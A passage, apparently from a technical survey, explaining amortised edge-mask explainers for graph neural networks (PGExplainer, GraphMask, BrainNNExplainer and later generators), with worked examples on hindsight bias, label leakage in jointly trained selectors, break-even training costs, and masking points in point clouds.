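PGExplainer computes the scores with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network of fully connected layers. Its input consists of the representations $z$ that the GNN's last layer gives to the nodes. To explain the prediction for node $v$, it computes

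$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

where the brackets join the three lists of numbers into one and $\Psi$ stands for the MLP's weights. The target node is part of the input because an edge can matter for one node's prediction and not for another's. In graph classification there is no target node, and the score is $\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$. Luo and colleagues used one hidden layer of 64 units. With 20 numbers per node, that makes about 4,000 weights for node classification, however large the graph is.

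The generator must give the same score to two edges with the same endpoint representations. In the bank graph of the first section, D and E stay at 4, A and B end at 8, and T ends at 6. The generator therefore receives (4, 8, 6) for both D→A and E→B, and (8, 6, 6) for both A→T and B→T. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the mask with the lowest loss kept one route from a fraudulent account and dropped the other. PGExplainer has to score the two routes alike, so it can produce that mask only by a chance draw.

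The same property is a problem when one of the edges is relevant and the other is not. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular models, describes pairs of edges where one is inside the relevant pattern and the other is outside it, but both join atoms whose last-layer representations are zero. Training cannot separate these edges. On this benchmark, PGExplainer did reasonably well only for one of the smallest patterns, which has three atoms.

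### The loss and its penalties

For a set of instances $\mathcal{I}$ (nodes or graphs to explain), with $K$ sampled masks each, PGExplainer minimises

$$-\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} P\big(Y=c \mid G^{(i)}\big)\,\log P\big(Y=c \mid \hat{G}^{(i,k)}\big)$$

Here $G^{(i)}$ is the original graph of instance $i$ and $\hat{G}^{(i,k)}$ is the same graph under its $k$-th mask. The sum over instances makes the method amortised, since one set of weights $\Psi$ has to serve all of them.

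The formula also differs from GNNExplainer's because it compares the masked prediction with the model's full set of class probabilities, not only with the predicted class, so the loss is lowest when the two predictions match. In the previous section's three-edge example, dropping the edge that counts against the prediction raised the probability from 0.881 to 0.953 and lowered GNNExplainer's loss. Under the formula above, the same change raises the loss from 0.365 to 0.406 because the masked probability is now too high. Keeping only the edge that contributes +2 reproduces 0.881 exactly, so the loss stays at 0.365.

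Luo and colleagues add GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties, with weights of 0.05 for size and 1 for entropy. They write the size penalty as the sum of the absolute scores $|\omega_{ij}|$. As written, this penalty would pull every score towards 0, and so every probability towards 0.5. The penalty has to apply to the mask values to make explanations smaller, as they intend.

They also propose two optional penalties. The budget penalty charges nothing until the mask exceeds a chosen size $B$:

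$$R_b = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{(i,j)} \hat{e}_{ij} - B\Big)$$

With a budget of 10, a mask that adds up to 8 costs nothing and one that adds up to 12.5 costs 2.5. The connectivity penalty applies to every pair of edges that share a node. If their mask values are $a$ and $b$, the pair costs

$$-a \log b - (1-a)\log(1-b)$$

The penalty is 0.33 for two neighbouring edges with mask values of 0.9, and the same for two with values of 0.1, but it rises to 2.08 when one value is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. It therefore favours neighbours that agree, whether the mask keeps or drops them. As a side effect, it penalises even a connected explanation at the border where kept edges meet dropped ones. In a connected graph, the penalty is zero only when the mask fully keeps every edge or fully drops every edge.

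Luo and colleagues left both optional penalties out of their main comparisons. They tested the connectivity penalty on a single prediction in a synthetic graph with added noise edges, where it turned scattered edges into a connected subgraph. In a later version of the paper, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues compute this penalty from the edge probabilities $\theta$ instead of the sampled values, which removes the sampling noise.

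### Training PGExplainer and explaining a new graph

Training for node classification proceeds as follows:

1. For each node to explain, extract the computation graph, run the GNN on it once, and store the final representations and the predicted probabilities.
2. Compute a score for every edge from the stored representations.
3. Draw $K$ masks per node from the binary concrete distribution and run the GNN on each masked graph.
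4. Add up the loss and the penalties, and update the MLP's weights by gradient descent.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of epochs.

The GNN's weights stay fixed, although the gradient passes through the GNN to the mask. For graph classification, each whole graph replaces a computation graph.

Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.003. The algorithm as printed makes one update per epoch, so Adam moves each weight by roughly 0.09 at most. This schedule would barely change a GNNExplainer mask value, but a PGExplainer score can change more because it depends on thousands of weights that all move together.

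To explain a new graph, the user runs the GNN once to get the node representations, passes each edge through the MLP once, and ranks the edges by $\omega$. This process needs no noise, gradients or labels, so it takes far less time than fitting a mask. If the user wants a mask value, it is $\sigma(\omega)$. The user still has to decide how many edges to keep.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues also describe a version in which the generator and the classifier train together. They first train the GNN alone, then update both networks so that the classifier predicts the true label from the full graph and from the sampled subgraphs. Because of this joint training, the mask no longer explains a model that existed beforehand. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes how such models usually work today. The generator scores edges from the encoder's node representations,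 and the encoder then runs again on the masked graph to produce the prediction. This second pass uses the mask without noise.

### Forcing hard masks during training

Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, changed PGExplainer because they were concerned that soft values might add evidence that the original graph did not contain. They sample a soft mask, round its values to 0 or 1 with a threshold, and run the model on the rounded mask. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they use a straight-through estimator, which skips the rounding in the backward pass and computes gradients as if the model had received the soft mask. With this estimator, the entropy penalty no longer seemed to help, so they dropped it.

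They also replaced the noise term $\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)$ with $-\log(-\log \epsilon)$ and observed values slightly closer to 0 or 1. The new noise is not centred on zero, so an edge with $\omega = 0$ exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.63 instead of 0.5, and $\sigma(\omega)$ is no longer the probability that an edge exceeds 0.5.

A standard GIN layer sums the representations of each node's neighbours and ignores edge weights, so a mask on those weights would have had no effect. Guerra and colleagues also had to change their models to multiply each message by its mask value.

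### GraphMask's gates

Schlichtkrull and colleagues took a different approach in GraphMask. Each edge gets a separate gate $z$ in each layer, and the gate depends only on what the model has at that layer:

$$z_{uv}^{(l)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(l-1)},\ h_v^{(l-1)},\ m_{uv}^{(l)}\big)$$

The function $g_\pi$ is a small network with weights $\pi$ that are the same for all graphs. Its inputs are the representations of the two nodes before layer $l$ and the message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ that the edge will carry.

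PGExplainer computes its scores from last-layer representations, which already contain almost everything that determines the prediction. GraphMask's gates cannot use information from later layers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues imposed this restriction to prevent hindsight bias, in which an explanation keeps only a minimal set of edges that reproduces a known prediction, even though the model used more edges. The gates also have no input for a target node, so if a GNN labels every node in a graph, one set of gates covers all those predictions unless the node features mark the target node.

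In the bank graph, each of the five edges has one gate in each of the two layers, which makes ten gates. Only four have to be open for T's score. These are D→A and E→B in the first layer, and A→T and B→T in the second. D→A can close in the second layer because whatever A receives then arrives too late to reach T. GNNExplainer gives D→A a single value for both layers, so it cannot show that the edge is needed only in the first.

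GraphMask replaces a dropped message by a learned baseline instead of zero:

$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(l)} = z_{uv}^{(l)}\, m_{uv}^{(l)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(l)}\big)\, b^{(l)}$$

The baseline $b^{(l)}$ is one vector per layer, the same for every edge and every graph, and training adjusts it together with the gates. It is useful because GNNs can be sensitive to the number of neighbours. Suppose a node averages four messages with values 6, 2, 2 and 2, which gives 3. If we delete the last three edges, the average rises to 6, and if we set their messages to zero, it falls to 1.5. If we replace those messages with a baseline of 2, the average stays at 3.

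A closed gate therefore shows that the model can do without the content of that message, but not that the edge could be removed from the graph, because the node still receives a replacement for the message.

GraphMask first runs the original model and computes all gates from that run. It then runs the model again with the masked messages, so the representations after the first layer reflect the gates already applied. It compares the outputs of the two runs. Some GNN implementations multiply whole matrices instead of handling messages one at a time. For these, Schlichtkrull and colleagues score an edge from its endpoints alone, because computing a message for every pair of nodes would take too many resources.

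### Gates that reach exactly zero

A binary concrete value is never exactly 0, but GraphMask needs gates that close completely and can still be trained by gradient descent. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore used the hard concrete distribution instead of straight-through estimators, whose gradients are biased. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) introduced this distribution for gates that multiply a network's weights, so that training can remove some of the weights.

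The hard concrete distribution draws a binary concrete value $s$, stretches the range from $(0,1)$ to a slightly wider interval $(\gamma, \zeta)$ with $\gamma < 0$ and $\zeta > 1$, and cuts off whatever lies outside $[0,1]$:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big)$$

Take $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$, and GraphMask's temperature of 1/3. For $\omega = 0$ and a draw of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the binary concrete value is 0.015. Stretching turns it into −0.08, and the cut-off sets it to exactly 0. (The appendix of the GraphMask paper prints the stretch with its ends swapped, which would turn high scores into closed gates.)

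The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\Big(\omega - \tau \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big)$$

With the values above this is $\sigma(\omega + 0.80)$. A gate with $\omega = 0$ is exactly 0 with probability 0.31, exactly 1 with probability 0.31, and in between otherwise. At $\omega = -3$ it is nonzero only a tenth of the time. GraphMask adds 2 to every score at the start of training so that about 94% of the gates begin at least partly open, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues found essential.

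Because the formula is smooth in $\omega$, gradient descent can minimise the expected number of open gates. GNNExplainer's size penalty is the same for ten edges at 0.1 as for one edge at 1. GraphMask's penalty counts every edge whose gate is not fully closed, so it is ten times as large for ten slightly open gates as for one open gate. An edge's importance in GraphMask is $P(z \neq 0)$, and after training these probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

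### A tolerance in place of a price

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer put a fixed price on each unit of mask. GraphMask instead minimises the number of open gates while the output changes by no more than a tolerance $\delta$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu \geq 0$, the problem over a dataset becomes

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\pi,\, b}\ \sum_{\text{graphs}} \Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{(u,v)} P\big(z_{uv}^{(l)} \neq 0\big) + \mu\,\big(D - \delta\big)\Big]$$

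where $D$ measures the difference between the original and the masked output. Two optimisers work on this together. While the outputs differ too much, the outer one raises $\mu$, and preserving the prediction gains weight against closing gates. Once the difference falls below $\delta$, it lowers $\mu$ again, and more gates close.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.03 in all their tasks. They also added gates one layer at a time, starting with the last layer and moving down.

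A tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it refers to the output the user cares about, but it still determines the size of the explanation. Suppose $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the bank graph, keeping a single route changes the fraud probability from 0.998 to 0.881, a divergence of 0.115, so a tolerance of 0.03 requires both routes, while a tolerance of 0.2 allows one. The objective has one multiplier for the whole dataset, so the tolerance limits only the average change. Individual graphs can exceed it, and a user relying on one explanation should check that graph's prediction separately.

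### One mask for all graphs

If the nodes of different graphs correspond to one another, a shared mask needs no generator at all. Brain networks have this property: every subject's graph has the same regions as nodes, in the same order, and the edge weights record how strongly the activity of two regions correlates. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *BrainNNExplainer*, fit a single matrix $M$ of free parameters to all subjects and apply it to each subject's weights $W$:

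$$W' = W \odot \sigma(M)$$

The parameters are optimised directly, as in GNNExplainer, but shared across all graphs, as in PGExplainer. Cui and colleagues first train a classifier to recognise a disease from the original graphs. They then freeze the classifier and fit $M$ with a loss that encourages its outputs on the masked graphs to match both its original predictions and the true diagnoses. The loss also includes size and entropy penalties. Finally, they train the classifier further on the masked graphs, so the final classifier differs from the one used to fit the mask.

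This design cannot show that a connection matters for one subject and not for another. Cui and colleagues compare the masked graph of a patient with that of a healthy person and find, for example, fewer connections within the default mode network in the patient with HIV. Since both graphs have the same mask, the difference must come from the subjects' own edge weights. The mask only determines which connections to look at, and it is learned from little data. The HIV dataset has 70 subjects and 90 regions, so $M$ has 8,100 entries, far more than the number of graphs available to fit them.

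A shared matrix also doesn't work for molecules, because the fifth atom of one molecule doesn't correspond to the fifth atom of another.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs mostly keep PGExplainer's combination of an MLP and random sampling, but several change the MLP's inputs. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs, where each edge is a typed fact such as "Paris, capital of, France" and a query asks for the missing end of a fact. An edge's score depends on its two endpoints, its relation type, and the entity and relation in the query, so the same fact can score high for one query and low for another. *NAEx* (2025) explains why a model matches a node in one network to a node in another. It uses one MLP for the edges of both networks and includes the matched node in the input.

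To encourage connected explanations, Kubo and colleagues use a random walk that starts from the query and its likely answers and is more likely to follow edges with high mask values. A loss term rewards high mask values on edges between the nodes that the walk visits most, and penalises high values elsewhere. This favours whole paths from the query to an answer, whereas Luo and colleagues' penalty compares neighbouring edges in pairs.

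Two designs replace the model that receives the masked graph. Kubo and colleagues train a second GNN on graphs with edges removed, more often far from the query than near it, and use its predictions to train the generator. Most GNNs have been trained only on unweighted edges, so STORE, the method in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), samples edge weights around a first explanation and retrains a surrogate GNN on the resulting weighted graphs. Both designs make the masked inputs more like the data used to train the model that receives them, but the mask then depends on the behaviour of a substitute for the model the user wants to understand.

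Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, change the loss. Their detector flags suspicious edges in a network that changes over time, based on the five most recent snapshots. The generator outputs a mask over edges and a second mask over snapshots. Besides asking that the kept edges preserve the prediction, the loss asks that the remaining edges fail to do so. If $m$ is the edge mask, $1-m$ is its complement, and the added term is

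$$\max\big(0,\ \kappa + \log P(\hat{y} \mid 1-m)\big)$$

With their setting of $\kappa = 2$, the term is zero once the model, given only the complement, assigns the original prediction a probability of at most $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. PGExplainer's loss has no such term, so PGExplainer can leave a second sufficient set outside the mask.

To learn which snapshots in time matter, Nekka and colleagues suppress the highest-scoring snapshot and penalise the generator if the prediction still holds. The snapshots' scores must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. They also measured whether the generator picks an influential snapshot, with a random choice giving a value of about 1. Over three training runs on one dataset, the penalty raised this measure from 1.08 to 1.60. Multiplying gradients by inputs reached 1.84 without any training, so the penalty improves the generator but does not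 make it the best method for this purpose.

They make two smaller changes that would also apply to static graphs. They limit the scores to a fixed range, which keeps the sampled masks from settling at a constant value. They also replace the size penalty with $(\bar{m} - 0.2)^2$, where $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value, because they later keep the top 20% of edges. A weak size penalty had left the average near 0.5, so the generator learned to rank edges on much denser graphs than those it was tested on.

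*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applies PGExplainer to transformers, the networks behind language models. The graph's nodes are the model's components, such as attention heads, and its edges are the paths that carry one component's output to another. Masking an edge replaces its contribution with the one the model computes on an altered prompt. PGExplainer's MLP scores each edge from fixed features of the model's weights, not from its activations, so every prompt for a given task gets the same scores. The result resembles BrainNNExplainer's single mask, except that an MLP produces it. Tan and colleagues fit a new MLP for each combination of model and task.

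The same paper describes another generator, Graph Circuit Learning, which is trained on models whose relevant edges are known by construction. It learns to predict those edges directly and then scores the edges of models and tasks outside its training set. Its training doesn't depend on whether a masked model preserves a prediction, but it does require models with known relevant edges.

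## What is gained and lost by sharing one generator?

A shared generator needs many runs of the model in advance, but then produces each mask almost instantly. Per-instance masks need no runs in advance, but each explanation then takes many. Sharing a generator can also raise or lower faithfulness, meaning how well a mask reflects what the model used. This effect is harder to measure than the time saved.

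### Training time and the break-even point

MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, contains 266,894 edges. To explain every molecule, GNNExplainer has to fit one value per edge, while PGExplainer fits only about 2,700 weights in total. To explain a single molecule, GNNExplainer fits about 62 values on average, but PGExplainer still has to fit all of its weights.

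If fitting a mask takes $T$ steps, GNNExplainer needs $O(T|E|)$ operations per explanation, since every step runs the model over all $|E|$ edges. A trained PGExplainer needs $O(|E|)$, for one run of the model and one score per edge. Luo and colleagues reported that this made PGExplainer up to 108 times faster. Their figure compares a finished generator with a mask fitted from scratch, so it leaves out the time spent training the generator. In the later version of their paper, Luo and colleagues also give times that include training, for MUTAG and five synthetic datasets:

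| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per mask | PGExplainer, per mask | Speed-up | PGExplainer with training | Masks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 ms | 10.9 ms | 59 | 4.6 s | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 ms | 24.1 ms | 29 | 25.4 s | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 690 ms | 6.4 ms | 108 | 6.1 s | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 ms | 6.7 ms | 106 | 18.5 s | 27 |
| BA-2motifs | 935 ms | 80.1 ms | 12 | 9.9 s | 12 |
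| MUTAG | 410 ms | 9.7 ms | 42 | 42.6 s | 107 |

The last column follows from the others if the time with training covers one training run and one explanation. Sharing saves time once the number of explanations $n$ satisfies

$$n\,(t_{\text{GNNExplainer}} - t_{\text{PGExplainer}}) > t_{\text{training}}$$

On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer takes about 6,084 ms to train, but each explanation then takes 684 ms less than with GNNExplainer, so its total time is lower from the ninth explanation onward. Including training, PGExplainer is almost nine times slower for a single explanation, 10 times faster for 100, and 55 times faster for 1,000. The speedup approaches the factor of 108 as the number of explanations grows.

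The speed-up also depends on the model. When Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a GCN, the speed-up ranged from 6 to 103 times. It also depends on GNNExplainer's settings, since halving the number of steps would roughly halve GNNExplainer's running time.

Luo and colleagues left out the training time because a generator can learn from few examples. They trained PGExplainer on 1 to 30 instances and tested it on others from the same dataset. With more training instances, it recovered the planted patterns better and its results varied less. We can estimate the computation needed for training by counting runs of the model. Thirty epochs on $N$ instances, with one sampled mask each, take $30N$ runs, while GNNExplainer takes 100 runs per mask at the library defaults. Training therefore takes about as much computation as $0.3N$ separate masks, so a user who wants to explain all $N$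 training instances already saves time.

### Hindsight bias in a star graph

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested faithfulness on a task where they knew which edges the model had to use. Each graph is a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes each joined to the centre by one edge. Every edge has a colour. A query names two colours, and the model must decide whether the graph has more edges of the first colour than of the second. The model was a one-layer GNN that used separate weights for each colour and summed the messages at the centre. It classified every example correctly.

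To do that, the model has to count both colours. The reference answer therefore contains exactly the edges of the two queried colours. In the table, precision is the percentage of kept edges that belong to the reference answer, and recall is the percentage of reference edges that the mask keeps. $F_1$ combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
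| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, not amortised | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges it can remove from one example without changing the prediction. GNNExplainer reached almost the same result as erasure search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best $F_1$ on validation data, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain GNNExplainer's low recall.

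A small star shows what went wrong. Suppose it has three red edges, two blue and two green, and the query asks whether red outnumbers blue. Let the model's score be $s = 10(r - b) - 5$, where $r$ and $b$ are the sums of the mask values on the red and blue edges, and let the probability of "yes" be $\sigma(s)$. With GNNExplainer's loss and a size penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, four hard masks compare as follows:

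| Edges kept | Score | Probability of "yes" | Loss $D$ | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 7 | 0.707 |
| Three red, two blue | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.507 |
| One red | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.107 |
| None | −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0 | 5.007 |

A mask that keeps only one red edge reproduces the prediction exactly, because one red edge and no blue edges give the same difference as three red and two blue. Its precision is 100 and its recall is 20. But the model reached its answer by subtracting two from three, which the mask doesn't show. A user who sees only the red edge would have no reason to expect that adding a third blue edge would lower the score to −5 and change the answer to "no".

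When blue edges outnumber red ones, the mask is even less informative. With two red edges and three blue, the model's score is −15 and its output is "no". The output is also "no" for an empty graph, where the score is −5, so the best mask keeps nothing.

This is the hindsight bias that GraphMask's gates are designed to avoid. Replacing GNNExplainer's loss with one that compares full probabilities would not help in the first star, because the single red edge leaves the probabilities unchanged.

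### Why the shared gates kept both colours

The amortised version of GraphMask has to learn one rule for all stars. In this model, every node starts with the same representation, which encodes only the query. The gate can give edges of different colours different probabilities of staying open, but two red edges give it identical inputs and so get the same probability.

A rule that keeps only red edges preserves the answer on the first star. On the star with two red edges and three blue, it raises the score from −15 to 15 and reverses the answer. A rule that keeps only blue edges fails on the first star, where the score becomes −25. A rule must keep both colours to preserve the answer on every star, but it can drop green edges without changing the answer.

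The version without amortisation has the same kind of gates and the same learned baseline but fits each gate separately to each test example, so the fall in recall from 100.0 to 26.2 is good evidence that sharing raised recall. The task also favours GraphMask, because a gate that cannot distinguish two red edges cannot learn to keep just one. If the outer nodes had different features, a shared gate could drop some of the red edges whenever the rest still gave the right answers.

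Sharing a generator was not enough to ensure a high $F_1$. The information bottleneck, which replaces messages with noise, used a trained network to set its gates but reached an $F_1$ of only 52.6. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients as the edge weights rise from 0 to 1, reached 90.8 without fitting a mask.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar contrast in a real model that answers questions from several documents. Its graph links mentions of people, places and other entities, and messages pass through three layers. Nobody knows which edges are correct in this task, so they compared the methods by layer. Amortised GraphMask kept 27% of the edges while accuracy changed by only 0.4%, and about half of the kept edges were in the first layer. Without amortisation, 0.4% of the kept edges were in the first layer and 91.0% were in the last. GNNExplainer likewise put 4.3% of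 its total mask value in the first layer.

Removing the first layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. This test doesn't depend on any mask, and its result is evidence against the per-instance masks. But it compares only whole layers, so it cannot confirm that GraphMask kept the right individual edges.

Because the same rule produced all the masks, Schlichtkrull and colleagues could also compare types of edge across examples. Some edges join mentions that a language tool identified as referring to the same entity, such as a name and a pronoun. In the dataset, 32.4% of these edges coincide with edges between mentions that have the same text, compared with only 2.3% of those GraphMask kept. They conclude that the model relies on the tool's links mainly in harder cases, where matching text doesn't already connect the mentions.

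### Generators that can read the answer

Sharing protects against hindsight bias only if the generator has no access to the answer. Suppose a generator for the stars took as input the centre's final representation, which encodes whether red outnumbers blue. It could learn to keep all red edges and drop all blue ones when the answer is "yes", and to drop everything when the answer is "no". The two stars above would then score 25 and −5, so both answers would stay the same. This rule has a lower penalty than keeping both colours, and it never keeps a blue edge.

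PGExplainer takes final-layer representations as input, so it could learn such a rule. GraphMask prevents this look-ahead, but the protection weakens in deeper models, because a gate in the third layer takes as input representations that already combine information from two steps away. Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not include PGExplainer or any other shared generator with look-ahead in the star experiment, so their results don't show how much of GraphMask's advantage comes from sharing and how much from preventing look-ahead.

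The danger is greater when the model and the generator are trained together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied L2X, a method that trains one network to select parts of an input and a second to predict the label from the selection. When the first network could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the second still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about which digit the image shows, but its position can serve as a code. The first network sees the whole image, so it can recognise a 7 and select the pixel that the second has learned to associate with 7.

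They proved that this is the best solution when the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalizes every selected feature. The optimum then selects at most one feature per input. The images have 784 pixels and only ten classes, so there are more than enough pixels to encode the class.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs whose features are each hidden or kept by a coin flip. Since the flips don't depend on the image, the evaluator cannot learn what the selected positions mean. L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They also trained a selector, REAL-X, against a predictor trained on random masks in the same way. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X.

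Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one feature determined which group of other features produced the label. L2X selected that feature in only 24% to 61% of cases, although it matters in all of them, while REAL-X selected it every time. In joint training, the selecting network can use the feature to choose the right group without passing the feature on.

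The proof does not cover a frozen model, which cannot learn a new code. A post-hoc generator can only use masks that the model already responds to, as in the example with the two stars. The version of PGExplainer that trains together with its classifier lacks this protection, because the classifier can adapt to the generator's masks.

Per-instance masks can overstate a prediction too. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation fitted to one class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out evidence for the others. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but leaving "denies" out of the note "pt denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%. They recommend explanations that keep all class probabilities close to the originals. PGExplainer's loss already favours such explanations, unlike GNNExplainer's.

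A mask can pass EVAL-X and still encode the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports two ways to encode the label in explanations of film reviews. One picks words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, and uses nothing from the model except that label. EVAL-X did not flag these explanations at lengths from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

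Because the generator reads the model's representations, running it again on its own explanation can change the edge scores, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* points out for jointly trained models. In the bank graph, account T ends at 6 on the full graph but at 2 when only the route from D remains. PGExplainer would receive (4, 8, 6) for the edge D→A the first time and (4, 8, 2) the second time, so it could score the same edge differently.

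### New inputs and rare patterns

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on new instances from the dataset it had trained on. Inputs of a different kind are a harder test. Suppose we train a generator only on stars where red edges outnumber blue ones. Dropping every blue edge never changes the prediction on these stars, so the generator learns to drop them all. On the star with two red edges and three blue, its mask then reverses the prediction. The mask alone doesn't show the error, but the user can find it by running the model once on the masked graph. GNNExplainer would avoid this error because it optimises each mask on the graph it explains.

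A generator can also miss patterns specific to one instance, even if that instance is in its training set. Its loss is a sum over many predictions, so a pattern that appears in only a few of them has little influence on the shared weights.

Nekka and colleagues compared both kinds of mask on one frozen detector of suspicious edges in a messaging network of 1,899 users. Each method had to keep the top 20% of the surrounding edges. They measured how far the probability of the original prediction dropped when the model received only the kept edges, and how far it dropped when those edges were removed. Both drops are given as fractions of the drop caused by masking everything. The combined score is higher when the first drop is small and the second is large. Stability measures how similar the ranking of edges remains after a small change to the input.

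| Method | Fall with only the kept edges | Fall without them | Combined score | Stability | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.820 | 0.228 | 0.201 | 0.002 | 0 ms |
| Gradient times input | 0.656 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.405 | 1.79 ms |
| Per-instance mask | 0.556 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.538 | 178 ms |
| Generator, basic loss | 0.800 | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.863 | 0.63 ms |
| Generator, full loss | 0.739 | 0.317 | 0.286 | 0.913 | 0.66 ms |

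Per-instance masks were the most faithful, mainly because the edges they kept preserved more of the prediction. Even so, the probability fell by more than half of the possible range, so neither approach found a sufficient set of edges. The shared generator was 268 times faster and far more stable. For all 1,653 test edges, the difference is about one second versus five minutes, which matters more for a continuous stream of alerts than for a single batch.

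High stability does not show that a mask explains the model, because a method that ranked edges by a fixed rule, whatever the model did, could be perfectly stable. The generator trained with the basic loss, which only rewards masks whose kept edges preserve the prediction, was highly stable but barely more faithful than a random mask. The full loss, which also rewards masks whose remaining edges fail to preserve the prediction, raised the combined score to 0.286. The standard deviation of that score between training runs was 0.078, not much less than the gap to the per-instance masks. Multiplying gradients by inputs beat both generators on the combined score and took under 2 ms per mask.

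### Refining a shared mask

Some hybrid methods first train a generator on many graphs and then fine-tune it on the graph they explain. The first stage learns what distinguishes the classes, and the second adapts the explanation to the individual graph. Fine-tuning adds some computation to every explanation, but it can start from a better mask than a random one.

Refitting a shared generator's mask to a single graph can also bring back hindsight bias. Suppose the generator gives the first star the correct mask, with the three red and two blue edges at 1 and the green edges at 0. If we then fit the mask values to this star alone, using GNNExplainer's loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ and no entropy penalty, gradient descent lowers the blue values to 0 and the red values until they add up to about 0.96. Stopping early would preserve more of the shared rule but leave less time to correct its mistakes.

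Fine-tuning the generator's weights does less damage than fine-tuning the mask values. The three red edges give the generator identical inputs, so it cannot single out one of them. But it can still drop both blue edges, because the loss on this star alone does not require it to keep them.

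## How are masks put on the points of a point cloud?

Most of the masks described so far act on edges. A model of point clouds either creates its own edges or uses none, so the mask has to act on the points. The difficulty is deciding what a low mask value should do to a point, since fitting one value per point is no harder than fitting one per edge.

### Removing a point and moving it

A hard mask drops a point by deleting it from the set, along with any edges to its neighbours. A soft mask needs a gradual version of this. Multiplying a point's coordinates by its mask value moves the point towards the origin instead of gradually removing it, because coordinates describe only its position. A point at (2, 0, 0) with a mask value of 0.5 moves to (1, 0, 0). With a mask value of 0, it moves to the origin, where the model still receives it.

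Suppose a simple PointNet has to tell a ring from a disc, both centred at the origin. For each point, it computes 1 minus the distance from the origin, then takes the maximum over all points. Every point on a ring of radius 1 gives 0, so the maximum is 0. A disc has points near its centre, so its maximum is close to 1. Deleting a point from the ring leaves the maximum at 0, but multiplying that point's coordinates by 0 moves it to the origin, which raises the maximum to 1. The model then classifies the ring as a disc because of a point that the mask was supposed to remove.

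*InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that PointNet classified a cloud as a guitar with 99.2% confidence even though all 1,024 of its points lay at the origin.

Multiplying coordinates by mask values also affects points unequally. A mask can move a point 0.1 from the origin by at most 0.1, and it cannot move a point at the origin. Masking a point at the origin therefore doesn't change the prediction, so the size penalty lowers its mask value however much the point matters. Li and colleagues describe a related bias in an older gradient method, which approximates removing a point by moving it slightly towards the cloud's centre. The method tended to pick clusters of points in the outer corners of objects, even for networks of very different designs.

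Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, call masking raw features or coordinates "inappropriate" because these values have physical meanings. They describe two alternatives that still let gradients reach the mask:

- A small network turns the point's raw features into a learned representation, and the mask multiplies that representation. The coordinates stay as they are.
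- The mask multiplies every message that the point sends to its neighbours.

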